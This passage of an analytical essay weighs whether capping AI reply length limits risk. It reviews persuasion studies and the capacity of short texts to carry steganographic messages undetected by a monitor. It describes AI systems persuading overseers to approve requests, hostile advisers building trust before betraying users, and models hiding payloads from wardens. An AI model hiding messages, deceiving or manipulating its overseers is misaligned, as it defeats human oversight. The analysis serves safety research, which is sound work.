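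The conversations also differed in length and content. Argyle and colleagues deliberately kept theirs short, at a few minutes at most, and told GPT-4 to imitate the way ordinary citizens try to persuade each other. When they had a model summarize the main argument in each condition, the summaries were much the same whether the AI had written one message or six. If persuasion comes from the amount of information, making the same argument over more turns shouldn't help much. The British conversations were longer, and some of the models had instructions to fill them with facts.

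A medical trial gives some support to the finding of no difference. *Effects of Static and Conversational AI-Generated Messages on Colorectal Cancer Screening Intent* (2025) compared a single AI message with a chatbot that used motivational interviewing, with a little over 200 people in each group. Compared with no message, the single message raised intention to take a stool test by 11.9 points and the chatbot raised it by 12.9. For a colonoscopy, the increases were 5.5 points for the message and 4.2 for the chatbot. Neither difference between the message and the chatbot was statistically significant. The interval for the stool-test difference runs from 3.4 points in favor of the message to 5.5 in favor of the chatbot, so the trial can't rule out a 41% advantage for conversation, which would be about 4.9 points. Motivational interviewing was also the style that did worst in the study by Argyle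 and colleagues.

*Games That Teach, Chats That Convince* (2026), by contrast, suggests that conversation can be more persuasive even when it contains no more information. Participants learned about recycling or public transit from an essay, a chatbot or a text-based game, all with the same content. Chatbot users reported a larger increase in how important they thought the subject was than essay readers did, but the same share of each group, 29%, reported a change in their intention to act. These results are people's own impressions of how they had changed, which are weaker evidence than ratings taken before and after.

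*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven older studies that compared AI with human persuaders. Whether the AI wrote one message or held a conversation made no significant difference by itself. But every study with messages under 200 words used a model from the GPT-3 generation, and every study with conversations used a newer one, so the comparison can't separate the effect of format from the effect of model quality.

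Length also varies naturally between conversations. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), people who got longer answers from a chatbot were not more persuaded than people who got shorter ones. This is weak evidence because the researchers didn't assign the lengths at random. A chatbot may write more for people who ask more questions or raise more objections, and these people could be harder to persuade in the first place.

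The evidence suggests that an AI limited to one message of about 200 words keeps at least two thirds of the persuasive effect it would have in conversation, and in some settings perhaps all of it. None of these studies tested a single fifty-word message. Something as small as an autocomplete suggestion influences people differently enough that it needs separate evidence.

### How long the effect lasts

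Most of the persuasion in these experiments wore off. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* surveyed 2,782 of its participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after one month and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

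These figures don't show whether the effect of short messages fades faster or slower than that of long ones. People who have had time to think about a message tend to keep the opinion they form, which would make the effect of short, slow replies last longer. But the unlimited AI, which sent long, instant messages, kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did.

If the effects of both kinds of message fade at the same rate, the benefit of a length limit fades too. That benefit was 4.2 points on the day, and with about 15% of it left after several months, it would be around 0.6 points. For slow-moving political opinions, that is close to nothing after a single conversation, though repeated conversations could sustain the effect.

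Fading matters much less when someone acts immediately. In the fourth experiment of the same paper, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with a control group, the AI raised donations by 21 pence per person and the fundraisers by about 7 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later, they could no longer detect an effect of either on donations, but the charity still had the money from the first round. Similarly, an AI has to persuade its keeper for only a moment to get a request approved or obtain a password.

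### When the reader is another AI

Many AI systems now write for other AI systems, which respond to length more crudely than people do. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had language models try to talk each other out of correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and varied the number of tokens the persuader could use. Longer messages usually worked better, although very long ones were sometimes little more persuasive.

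They then tested whether the extra words had to mean anything to persuade the reader. The persuader was a small reasoning model. When it sent only its final argument, the reader switched to the wrong answer 46.3% of the time. When it also sent its reasoning, which averaged 362 tokens, the rate rose to 65.8%. The researchers next replaced the reasoning with filler of the same length. Meaningless padding (62.3%) and random tokens (61.6%) worked nearly as well as the real reasoning, and repeating the conclusion worked better (70.9%).

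Finally, they fixed the length of the filler. The table gives the percentage of answers that switched.

| Filler added to the argument | 20 tokens | 100 tokens | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless padding | 47.0 | 52.5 | 65.4 | 67.8 |
| Random tokens | 54.7 | 59.2 | 61.8 | 66.2 |
| Repeated conclusion | 62.3 | 66.7 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

This is the clearest evidence in these studies that length itself makes text more persuasive, because only the length of the padding changed. A person would presumably notice a page of random tokens and trust the writer less. For an AI reader, a cap would remove nearly all of the padding's persuasive effect, since 20 tokens of it did barely better than none.

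A length cap is less effective against repetition. Twenty tokens of repeated conclusion, added to the persuader's ordinary argument, achieved about half the gain that 1,000 tokens did. In another test, Zhao and colleagues kept the filler at 362 tokens. When the conclusion appeared once, surrounded by padding, the reader switched about 73% of the time. Repeating it up to ten times made hardly any difference.

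The reader in these filler tests was Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model. The correct answer was always option A and the wrong one always option D, which may have affected the rates. More capable models were generally harder to persuade in the wider experiment. Zhao and colleagues also found a defense that doesn't involve length. When they told the reader to check the logic and evidence of each message and look for unsupported claims, it gave up correct answers less often. However, the instruction can also make a model reject corrections it should accept.

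## Influence from a phrase or a single choice

The word-limited AI in the previous section still wrote about 350 words per conversation, which was enough for a dozen claims. A much tighter cap would leave almost no room for facts or reasons. Even then, an AI could suggest a phrase to someone who is writing, give a bare verdict, or remind someone of something they already half intend to do. In experiments, all three had some influence on what people said or did.

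### Finishing someone's sentence

Autocomplete tools suggest how a sentence might continue, and the writer can accept or ignore the suggestion. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026, Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues tested whether biased suggestions change what writers think. Their two experiments had 2,582 participants and were preregistered, meaning the researchers fixed their plans in advance. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal. Some wrote without help, and others received suggestions from an AI set up to favor one side.

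According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw the biased suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position, on a scale from 1 to 5, than people who didn't see them. Half a point on that scale equals 12.5 points out of 100, so the shift was at least as large as the 9.7 points that the word-limited AI achieved in conversation. The comparison is rough because the topics, participants and scales all differed.

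The suggestions contained some argument. In one example, a participant typed "In my view" and the AI offered 20 words saying that the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. Someone writing an essay could see several suggestions like this.

But the content of the suggestions explains only part of the effect. The suggestions influenced people less when the researchers presented them as static text than when the writing assistant offered them. A word cap would apply equally to both formats. The researchers attribute part of the difference to people working the AI's viewpoint into their own writing. Yet Science News reports that the shift also appeared among participants who accepted none of the suggestions. Perhaps seeing a suggestion mid-sentence affects which arguments come to mind. Participants chose whether to accept suggestions,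 though, so those who accepted none may have differed from the rest in other ways.

Most participants didn't realize that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them. About three quarters of those who received AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", although some may have agreed with the AI from the start. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not reduce the effect. "Nothing helped," Naaman said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*. Developers therefore can't assume that a warning label will counter any influence that remains under a length limit.

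The result also fits an earlier experiment, which Waldron (2023) describes in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*. More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Working with a biased assistant doubled the chance that someone's paragraph took the assistant's side. In a survey afterwards, people who had used one also reported sharing its opinion significantly more often.

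### A verdict without reasons

A bare recommendation for or against something conveys one bit. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested whether such a recommendation needs an argument to be influential. They used the bridge version of the trolley dilemma, asking 1,269 participants whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five people. Each participant first read advice for or against sacrificing one life to save five. Some saw ChatGPT's full answer, and others saw only the sentence containing the recommendation. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT or to an unnamed "moral advisor". The table shows the percentage of participants in each condition who then said pushing the stranger was right.

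| Source and form of advice | Advised to push | Advised not to push | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70 | 27 | 43 |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77 | 23 | 54 |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75 | 18 | 57 |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78 | 19 | 59 |

Removing the argument made no statistically significant difference to whether people followed the advice from either source. Among people who followed ChatGPT's advice, those who had seen the argument found the advice more plausible (4.31 against 3.49 on a scale from 0 to 6). Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find a dilemma unpleasant to think about and that any advice gives them an easy way to stop.

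This seems to contradict the evidence that persuasion depends on the number of claims, but the tasks are quite different. Someone discussing a policy can learn relevant facts, whereas someone reading the trolley dilemma has all the facts at the start and only has to choose. An argument may add little when the reader mainly wants someone else to make the choice.

The gaps in the table also overstate how far the advice moved people, because they compare two groups who received opposite advice. There was no group that received no advice. If both kinds of advice had equally large effects, each effect would be about half the gap, or 27 points for ChatGPT without an argument. The researchers also counted only people who correctly recalled both the advice and its source, which left out those who had paid the least attention.

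### How one-bit answers build up a bias

An AI's answers can also change the judgments people make before they see its next one. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second per set and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but a first group of 50 people showed a slight bias, answering "more sad" 53% of the time.

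The researchers trained a neural network on those answers, and it answered "more sad" 65% of the time. It exaggerated the bias because the human answers were often wrong. This made the faces a poor guide to what people had answered, so the network predicted better by favoring the more common answer. In an extreme test, the researchers trained the network on random answers, 53% of which were "more sad", and it then called every set of faces more sad.

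New participants worked alongside the biased network for 300 trials. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could then change theirs. They switched in 32.7% of trials when the network disagreed with them and in 0.3% when it agreed. In a separate experiment, people who saw no one else's answer changed theirs in about 4% of trials. So a one-bit disagreement made switching roughly eight times as common as it was when people saw no other answer.

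The slower effect appeared in the answers people gave before seeing the network's. They answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time before working with the network, 50.7% in the first block of trials with it, and 61.4% in the last, which was not far from the network's own rate. Each of the network's answers had little effect on its own, but people who repeatedly saw it lean towards "more sad" gradually came to do the same.

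The network's answers held at most 300 bits in total, about as much as 60 words of ordinary prose. Resetting the AI after every question wouldn't have prevented the effect, because the people carried the bias from one trial to the next.

Participants' bias still grew, but by less, when the researchers presented the network as another person. It did not grow when participants interacted with real people, whose answers were less biased than the network's. Glickman and Sharot also found that working with an accurate AI improved people's judgments, so short answers can correct people as well as mislead them.

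### When people ignore the verdict

People often stick with their first answer when judging a subject they know well. In *Decreasing Differences in Expert Advice*, Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2024) asked 102 tournament chess players in Lebanon to evaluate 20 positions, choosing one of four answers for each. The players then saw a human adviser's choice, which is 2 bits of advice, and could revise their own. One adviser was an International Master who was right 75% of the time, and the other was a casual player who was right 15% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing.

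About three quarters of the players' answers stayed the same. Even when players knew the advice came from the master and disagreed with it, they adopted his answer only about 40% of the time. Better use of his advice would have raised the share of correct answers by another 30 percentage points among the weaker half of the players and 22 points among the stronger half.

This caution offers some protection against bad advice, but the researchers found no evidence that players could tell good advice from bad when they didn't know which adviser an answer came from. Casual advice reduced the weaker players' accuracy from 31% to 26%. Experts can also undervalue a machine's advice. In an interview with MIT IDE, MIT's program on the digital economy, a researcher described "AI neglect" among people reading chest X-rays, who gave the AI's assessment too little weight.

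### Chess advice, one move at a time

Chess is a convenient setting for studying short advice because computers play far better than people and can measure how much each mistake worsens a player's position. It also has a famous example of how much a single bit of information can matter at a critical moment. In a 1996 game against Viswanathan Anand, Garry Kasparov considered a tempting pawn move for a long time and decided against it. The game ended in a draw, and his helpers told him afterwards that the move would have won. Kasparov drew this lesson himself, according to ChessBase's *Professor builds better program to detect cheating in chess*.

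An experiment with about 300 players supports him. In *Should AI nudge you or tell you what to do*, Poulidis, Ge and colleagues describe games in which an AI either revealed the best move at critical moments or only flagged the moment as important. A typical position has 30 to 40 legal moves, so naming one conveys about 5 bits, while the flag conveys at most one bit. For expert players, the flag provided more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the move. Weaker players gained less from it, presumably because they were less able to find the right move after seeing the flag.

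Players who saw the best move made more mistakes and took longer on the moves that followed, while those who saw only the flag played better afterward. The AI in this experiment was reliable and the players trusted it, so the results don't show what a deceptive adviser could do with the same few bits.

*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues, 2020) proposes an experiment that could measure how much the length of an AI's advice matters. A chess player would receive advice from an oracle that wants them either to win or to lose, but the player wouldn't know which. The oracle would be hostile often enough that always obeying it would be worse than always ignoring it. Researchers could limit its messages to one suggested move, or allow several moves or moves with justifications.

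A hostile oracle has to find moves that look good to the player but turn out badly later, because the player would notice if it suggested the worst move and stop listening. It therefore needs to understand how people think about chess. Knowing the player also matters for honest advice. The analysis in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) implies that an AI that can make only one suggestion should pick the move that works best given how the person will actually play on. The strongest move in theory may depend on a follow-up the person won't find.

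Miller and colleagues also use a simpler game to show why people might follow an adviser they distrust. A prize is behind one of N doors, and the oracle names a door. Guessing wins with probability 1/N, while obeying wins whenever the oracle is friendly. With 100 doors, obeying is better even if the oracle is 95% likely to be hostile, because it gives a 5% chance of winning and guessing gives only 1%.

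In another version, the player opens two doors in turn, and the oracle gives advice before each. One door hides a great prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. A friendly oracle can prove itself by naming the great prize first, because a hostile one would never give that away. Now suppose one door hides a trap that works only if the player opens it second and does far more harm than the great prize does good. A hostile oracle would now give away the great prize to earn the player's trust, and would copy anything else a friendly oracle did to prove itself. The deception takes only two door numbers, about 13 bits with 100 doors, so a length limit would do little to prevent it.

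*Deception Chess* was an informal trial in which human advisers could give advice of any length. A player named Alex played against a chess program with help from three stronger players, two of whom were secretly trying to make him lose. They discussed the moves freely for about two and a half hours. Alex won, but afterwards he gave a 70% probability to the wrong adviser being the honest one.

The adviser who fooled Alex had planned to win his trust with good advice and then betray him, but the program played so badly that the adviser never got the chance. He once made up a warning that Alex's queen would get trapped, and it turned out to be correct. Alex also rejected a winning move from the honest adviser because it looked suspicious. He had focused on judging the moves rather than testing the advisers, and he found it much easier to judge a suggested move than to find the best one himself.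 One game between players of fairly similar strength is weak evidence about an AI that sees much further ahead than its user, and the advisers in this game were not limited to suggesting moves.

### Reminding people to act

A message can prompt people to act without changing their opinions if they already half intend to act. Text messages that encourage people to vote are a good test of this, because researchers can check public records to see who voted. The largest published experiment, by Haenschen, Mann and DeMora, covered about 7.1 million people during the 2018 US midterm elections. Northeastern Global News' *Political texts can boost voter turnout, but only slightly, study finds* (2026) reports that the messages raised turnout by 0.25 percentage points, or 2.5 extra voters per thousand people.

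VoteAmerica's *We sent 25 million "cold" text messages and ran 16 different RCTs* describes a comparison of message wordings from the 2018 program. The most effective version used 25 words to thank people for being registered and remind them that whether they vote is public record. It raised turnout by 0.50 points, compared with 0.26 points for a version telling people they had the power to influence the election. The standard wording had no statistically significant effect. However, the public-record message did no better than the standard one in a later runoff in Mississippi, so its advantage may not be reliable.

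Several results suggest that these messages mostly work on people who are close to voting anyway:

- Messages that encouraged only early voting led people to vote sooner but did not increase the number who voted.
- Messages had no effect on people who were already very likely to vote.
- In a Finnish trial with voters aged 18 to 29, described in *Who is Mobilized to Vote by Short Text Messages?* (2024), turnout rose by about 0.9 points. The largest effects were among people who seldom vote but are very interested in voting.

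Effects elsewhere have been larger. Bhatti, Dahlgaard and colleagues, in *Moving the campaign from the front door to the front pocket*, found an average increase of 0.74 points across four Danish experiments with more than 300,000 voters. *When is a Reminder Enough?* reports 4.58 points among young native Norwegians in municipal elections, but this figure covers only one subgroup and is far above the other results. People wrote all these messages, so the trials show what a short reminder can do, but not whether an AI could write a better one.

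An effect of 0.25 points is tiny for any one recipient, but it can matter in a close election. Naaman told Science News that 20,000 people in Pennsylvania would be enough to change the result of an election. At 0.25 points, a sender would have to message 8 million people to bring out 20,000 extra voters. Those voters would all have to favor the same side to shift the result by that much, so the sender would need to choose recipients by their likely vote. Each message could then be short, true and harmless by itself, and someone checking the messages one at a time would see nothing wrong. The stock tip discussed earlier has a similar problem.

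### Firm convictions and manipulation

None of these experiments shows a short message overturning a firm conviction. The trolley experiment comes closest, because people usually judge that pushing the stranger is wrong, yet most participants advised to push said it was right. But they were answering a hypothetical question in a five-minute survey. People are even less likely to have strong feelings about the average mood of 12 faces.

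Many people have firm views on the death penalty, but the autocomplete result is an average, so a half-point shift could come mainly from undecided people. The safest reading is that a few words can change an uncertain judgment or prompt an action that was already likely. That covers many important decisions, including some that an AI's overseers make, such as whether a borderline request looks safe enough to approve.

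Not all of this influence is manipulation. Most people texted the address of their polling place would presumably accept the text's influence if they knew exactly how it worked. Reminding them that their voting record is public is more debatable, because it openly pressures them. Biased autocomplete fits the definition best, because the AI favored one side and most people didn't notice. Even so, some writers may have accepted a phrase because it matched what they already meant.

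A length limit can't separate honest suggestions from biased ones, because both can have the same number of words. The bias may not be visible in a single answer. In the face experiment, "more sad" was the correct answer half the time, so anyone reviewing one of the network's answers would have had little reason to object. The bias was visible only across all the answers, 65% of which were "more sad".

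## How much hidden content a short text can hold

The second premise of the argument for length limits is that a shorter text can hide less information. Theory and measurement both support this, but a short text can still hide more than its length suggests. Even a fifty-word reply that persuades nobody can carry a message to someone other than its apparent reader.

### Why ordinary text has room for a message

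There is usually more than one natural way to continue a sentence. An email that begins "Thanks for" might go on with "your message" or "getting in touch". If the sender and one reader had agreed beforehand on what each phrase meant, that reader would learn something from the choice, while everyone else would see only a polite email.

Language models have plenty of this freedom because they normally choose their words partly by chance. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. This is why a chatbot can give two different answers to the same question, both normal. When a text carries a hidden message, the message replaces chance in determining which normal answer appears. A reader who has the same model and shares a secret key with the sender can recover the message from the word choices,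 which look random to anyone without the key.

A filter that searches for forbidden words or topics can't detect a message hidden in sentences the model might have written anyway.

### The entropy ceiling

Christian Cachin gave "looking ordinary" an exact meaning in 1998. As *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) restates it, a hiding system is perfectly secure if texts with hidden messages have exactly the same probability distribution as texts without them. The usual measure of the difference is

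D = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)]

where P(x) is the probability of a text x in ordinary output and Q(x) is its probability in output with hidden messages. When D is zero, the two kinds of output are statistically identical. A warden can then do no better than guess, however many texts they collect.

This requirement limits how much the sender can say. Suppose a model is describing the weather, and the next word is "cold" with probability 90% or "wet" with probability 10%. To send a full bit with that word, the sender would have to use both equally often. "Wet" would then appear five times as often as it should, D would be 0.53 bits for that one choice, and a warden with enough samples would notice. A sender who keeps to 90% and 10% can send at most 0.47 bits, the entropy of the choice, and could send nothing if "cold" were certain.

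The same limit applies to a whole text. What a reader can learn about a secret message M from a text S is

I(M; S) = H(S) − H(S | M)

where H(S) is the entropy of the text and H(S | M) is the entropy left over once the message is known. The second term can't be negative, so the text can never convey more than H(S). If n tokens have an average entropy of H bits each, the ceiling is nH. Halving the number of tokens roughly halves it.

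Senders can get very close to this ceiling. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (Ryabko and Ryabko, 2008) proved that a perfectly undetectable system can hide information at a rate arbitrarily close to the entropy of the text it imitates. *Using Kolmogorov Complexity for Understanding Some Limitations on Steganography* (2009) notes that, for a wide class of sources, such systems are simple and transmit an amount of hidden information proportional to the length of the text.

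There are exceptions, which depend on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that can produce something. Ryabko and Ryabko showed that for some sources of text, any system that hides an amount proportional to length must be exponentially complex. Some assumptions about the source are therefore necessary, and in practice the sender needs a good description of ordinary text. Nobody has an exact formula for how people write, so a sender can't hide messages perfectly in imitation human prose. But a language model computes the probabilities of its own words at every step, so an AI system hiding messages in its own output has the description it needs.

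A related bound covers the case where a model rewrites an existing text and keeps its meaning. Shportko (2026), in *Kolmogorov Complexity Bounds for LLM Steganography and a Perplexity-Based Detection Proxy*, proved that

C(M₂) ≥ C(M₁) + C(P) − O(log n)

where C is Kolmogorov complexity, M₁ is the original text, M₂ is the rewritten one, P is the payload and n is the combined length. The payload adds about its own complexity to the text, apart from a small correction. This doesn't give the warden a ready-made test, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. The warden also rarely has the original for comparison.

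### Measured capacities

Experiments have now come close to the ceiling. *Provably Secure Steganography Based on List Decoding* (Pang and Bai, 2026) tested three open chat models with about 7 billion parameters each. The models answered everyday instructions in up to 800 tokens, using their full vocabulary and unaltered probabilities, and produced 1,000 texts in each test. *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (Yan and Murawaki, 2026) used GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to continue 1,000 passages of web text from their first ten words, with a random 128-bit message hidden in each continuation.

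The last column of the table applies each rate to a fifty-word text of 65 tokens.

| Model | Study | Entropy per token | Hidden bits per token | Available information used | Hidden bits in 50 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | Pang and Bai | 0.67 | 0.67 | 99% | 44 |
| Mistral | Pang and Bai | 0.80 | 0.79 | 98% | 52 |
| Qwen2 | Pang and Bai | 1.59 | 1.60 | 99% | 104 |
| GPT-2 | Yan and Murawaki | 5.93 | 5.93 | 100% | 385 |

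Qwen2's rate is slightly above its entropy, presumably because entropy is an average and some texts contain more surprising words than others.

Capacity varies almost ninefold between models, so a word cap alone doesn't determine how much a text can hide. Part of the gap comes from the models and part from the task, since answering a question leaves less choice of words than continuing a random web page. Newer models tend to put most of their probability on a few words, and *A high-capacity linguistic steganography based on entropy-driven rank-token mapping* (2025) identifies this lower entropy as a further limit on hidden capacity. The earlier estimate of 240 bits for fifty words came from human-written stories. By these measurements, a chatbot's answer of the same length can hide roughly 44 to 104 bits. All four models are now old, so a current system's capacity could fall outside that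 range.

How much a text can hide also depends on the encoding method, up to a limit set by the entropy. Pang and Bai ran seven earlier methods on the same models, and on Llama 3 these hid between 0.34 and 0.63 bits per token. Some of the methods have very weak guarantees. Meteor, for example, guarantees at least (H − 1)/2 bits per token, which is negative when the entropy H is 0.67. Pang and Bai proved a guarantee that falls short of the entropy by only a small term. A word cap based on the weakest older method would therefore have underestimated the capacity by about half. Basing the cap on the entropy is safer, because no future method can exceed it and stay undetectable.

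The same arithmetic applies to very short messages. With GPT-2, Yan and Murawaki varied the secret from 32 bits to 8,192 and used between 99% and just over 100% of the available entropy every time. At 5.93 bits per token, a 32-bit secret takes five or six tokens. Pang and Bai's method lost some efficiency on shorter secrets because it has some fixed overhead, but neither study found a length below which hiding stopped working.

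Attempts to detect hidden messages did about as well as guessing. Pang and Bai trained a detector on texts with and without hidden messages, and its F1 score, which balances missed texts against false alarms, was between 50% and 51% on all three models. Yan and Murawaki mixed 250 texts of each kind and asked three people which ones contained hidden information, and they were right 47% to 51% of the time, depending on the model.

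In their survey, Yan and colleagues call security evaluations of this type unrealistic. The tests compare a model's hidden-message texts with its ordinary texts, so they don't show that either would pass as human writing. That is a serious weakness for a dissident who wants to post as an ordinary person. It matters less for an AI system under supervision, because its overseers already know that a machine wrote the text and would compare it with the model's ordinary output.

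### Errors when the text is read back

The sender produces tokens, but the reader receives only text and has to split it into tokens again, which may not give the same tokens. A model might write "nobody" as "no" followed by "body", while the reader's software might treat it as a single token. The reader then sees a different sequence of choices, and one mistake can make everything decoded after it wrong.

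Yan and Murawaki (2025), in *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models*, measured how often this happens. They generated 1,000 texts for each model and length and counted those with at least one mismatch.

| Model | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens | 200 tokens | 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 (English) | 3.9% | 8.1% | 17.7% | 33.6% | 53.0% |
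| Swallow (Japanese) | 3.9% | 5.0% | 9.6% | 15.5% | 34.2% |
| Qwen2.5 (Chinese) | 8.7% | 11.1% | 18.1% | 39.4% | 66.4% |

Fewer than 0.6% of tokens were involved at any length, but the risk adds up as a text gets longer. Without any correction, the reader failed to recover hidden 128-bit messages correctly about 10% of the time with Llama 2, 5% with Swallow and 7% with Qwen2.5.

Short texts are less prone to these errors. Capping replies at 50 tokens instead of 400 reduces what each one can hide but makes each hidden message much more likely to arrive intact.

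Several published methods remove the errors completely, but according to Yan and colleagues, no existing correction combines provable security with high capacity. Yan and Murawaki's correction slightly changes the model's probabilities, which a detector can exploit. On Llama 2, a trained detector was right 77% of the time when texts made with the correction carried 2 to 3 bits per token, and 85% of the time at 3 to 4 bits.

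The sender and receiver also need to run the same model in the same way. Yan and colleagues point out that commercially hosted models don't always give the same probabilities for the same prompt, which makes hidden messages harder to recover. Two copies of one model on the same computer system would meet this condition more easily than an outsider with a laptop.

### A hidden text as long as the visible one

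Norelli and Bronstein (2025), in *LLMs can hide text in other text of the same length*, showed that a model can hide one meaningful passage inside another with exactly the same number of tokens. In one example, they hid a paragraph accusing Julius Caesar of tyranny in a recipe for roast boar, and separately in a speech praising Caesar. Anyone with the secret key and the same model can recover the original word for word. An open model with 8 billion parameters is enough, and hiding or recovering a paragraph takes seconds on a laptop.

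To test whether the results looked natural, they collected 1,000 Reddit posts and comments that were too recent to be in Llama 3's training data, and cut each to 85 tokens. They scored how plausible a text was by multiplying the probabilities that Llama 3 gave to its tokens:

p(A) = p(a₁) × p(a₂ | a₁) × … × p(aₙ | a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

This product shrinks as a text gets longer, so they only compared texts of equal length. They picked three posts, one of average plausibility and one near each extreme, and hid each in 100 different texts. All the resulting texts scored within the range of the real posts, while strings of random words or characters did not.

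The texts were still less probable, on average, than the posts hidden in them. Ordinary prose has many points where only one word fits. After a passage about Britain and the Gallic wars that ends in "Gaius Julius", Llama 3 gives "Caesar" a probability above 95%. A text that carries a secret may need a different word at such a point, and each unlikely word lowers the probability of the whole text. Someone who has both texts can usually use a language model to identify the original. This is little help to a warden, who normally sees only the text that contains the hidden one.

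A hidden text can be as long as its cover without contradicting the entropy ceiling, because the ceiling limits only undetectable bits, and Norelli and Bronstein don't claim perfect undetectability. Meaningful prose is also so predictable that fifty words of it hold only about 240 bits. If a chatbot's fifty-word answer has room for 44 to 104 undetectable bits, hiding 240 bits in it exceeds the ceiling by a factor of two to five. The answer may look fine to a person and still differ statistically from what the model would normally write.

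How well a short text can hide a payload depends more on how predictable the payload is to the model than on how many words it has. When Norelli and Bronstein hid a string of 32 random-looking characters (128 bits), the recipe became incoherent, with phrases such as "deep cooks souls pocket magazine pages". The string was much shorter than the paragraph about Caesar, but the model couldn't predict any of it.

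A word cap limits hidden text no more tightly than visible text. Norelli and Bronstein describe a company that appears to offer a safe chatbot but hides an unrestricted model's answers inside the safe model's replies. Under a fifty-word cap, each reply could still hide a fifty-word answer, and an inspector who read every visible reply would find them all acceptable.

Trying keys on a suspicious text wouldn't reliably reveal a hidden message either. A wrong key can produce a different message that also makes sense, so the warden may not know which message is real, and a sender under pressure could hand over a key that reveals something harmless.

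Ghantous and Mantzaris (2026) later formally analyzed the method in *CARTS*. They proved that recovery is exact if both sides compute identical results, and on Llama 3 the method recovered the original text correctly in every case they tested. They also showed that changing one token of the visible text can corrupt the hidden text from that point on.

### Where same-length hiding breaks down

Success also depends heavily on subject matter. *Semantic Length Limits in LLM Based Steganography* (Stinebrickner, Mantzaris and Ghantous, 2026) reports 2,600 trials of the same method, with hidden texts of 10 to 500 tokens in ten scenarios. The length at which quality broke down ranged from 20 to 450 tokens (about 15 to 340 words), depending only on the scenario. Messages could be much longer in scenarios where the text was easier for the model to predict, which is consistent with the failure of the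 random string.

This helps a warden in some cases, because a method that fails after 15 words is of limited use with or without a cap. But it doesn't help the warden choose a cap. A limit of fifty words, or 65 tokens, is well above the breakdown point in the worst scenario for hiding text, so it has no effect when hiding fails that early. In the best scenario, the limit cuts the longest possible hidden text by about 85%, but the remaining text is still well within the range the method can handle.

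The ten scenarios are also weak evidence of the maximum amount of hidden content possible, because a sender could look for a favorable scenario and the breakdown points apply to one method with particular settings. Methods that carry fewer bits per token and preserve the model's probabilities have no comparable breakdown, because their output is statistically the same as ordinary text at any length.

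### What a fifty-word reply can hide

Most of these studies use a separate method to hide messages in a model's output, but a model can also learn to hide them itself. *Language Models can Learn High-Capacity Secure Steganography* (2026) describes a model trained to hide random 128-bit secrets in its text at about 1.8 bits per token. In the paper's tests, paraphrasing the text destroyed the message, raising the share of wrong bits from 12.8% to 48.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

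At that rate, a fifty-word reply of about 65 tokens can hold 65 × 1.8 = 117 bits, enough to pick out one message from about 10³⁵. The whole 128-bit secret would need about 71 tokens, or 55 words, so a fifty-word cap would cut off the last 11 bits.

The 117 bits are a gross figure, because about one bit in eight was wrong even before anyone paraphrased the text. A sender can correct errors by adding redundancy, which uses up some of the room. If the errors fall at random, the share left for reliable content is

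1 + 0.128 log₂ 0.128 + 0.872 log₂ 0.872 ≈ 0.45

or about 52 of the 117 bits. That is similar to the 44 and 52 bits that Pang and Bai's rates give for Llama 3 and Mistral, and about half of what Qwen2 could carry.

Using the gross figure of about 2.3 hidden bits per word, a 500-word reply could hold 1,170 bits, a 200-word reply 468 and a ten-word reply 23. In practice, capacity probably falls a little more slowly than length. Norelli and Bronstein note that language models usually give lower probabilities to the first tokens of a text, when there is little context. The opening words that a cap keeps therefore tend to offer more choice than the later ones it removes.

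Cutting replies from 500 words to 50 removes about nine tenths of the hidden capacity. This makes it harder to smuggle out a long document in a single reply, but it makes no difference to someone who needs to send only ten bits, because five words would be enough. The capacity keeps shrinking in proportion as the cap gets shorter, and it reaches zero only when the system has no choice about what to write.

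## How small a useful signal can be

The usefulness of a hidden message to the reader who decodes it depends partly on what the sender and reader have agreed beforehand. The amount of hidden information a text can hold therefore doesn't show how useful the message would be.

### A signal agreed in advance

On the night of April 18, 1775, colonists in Boston wanted to tell people across the river in Charlestown which way British troops were leaving the city. Two men hung two lanterns in the steeple of the Old North Church to signal that the troops were crossing the water. Under the code Paul Revere had arranged beforehand, one lantern would have meant that they were going by land.

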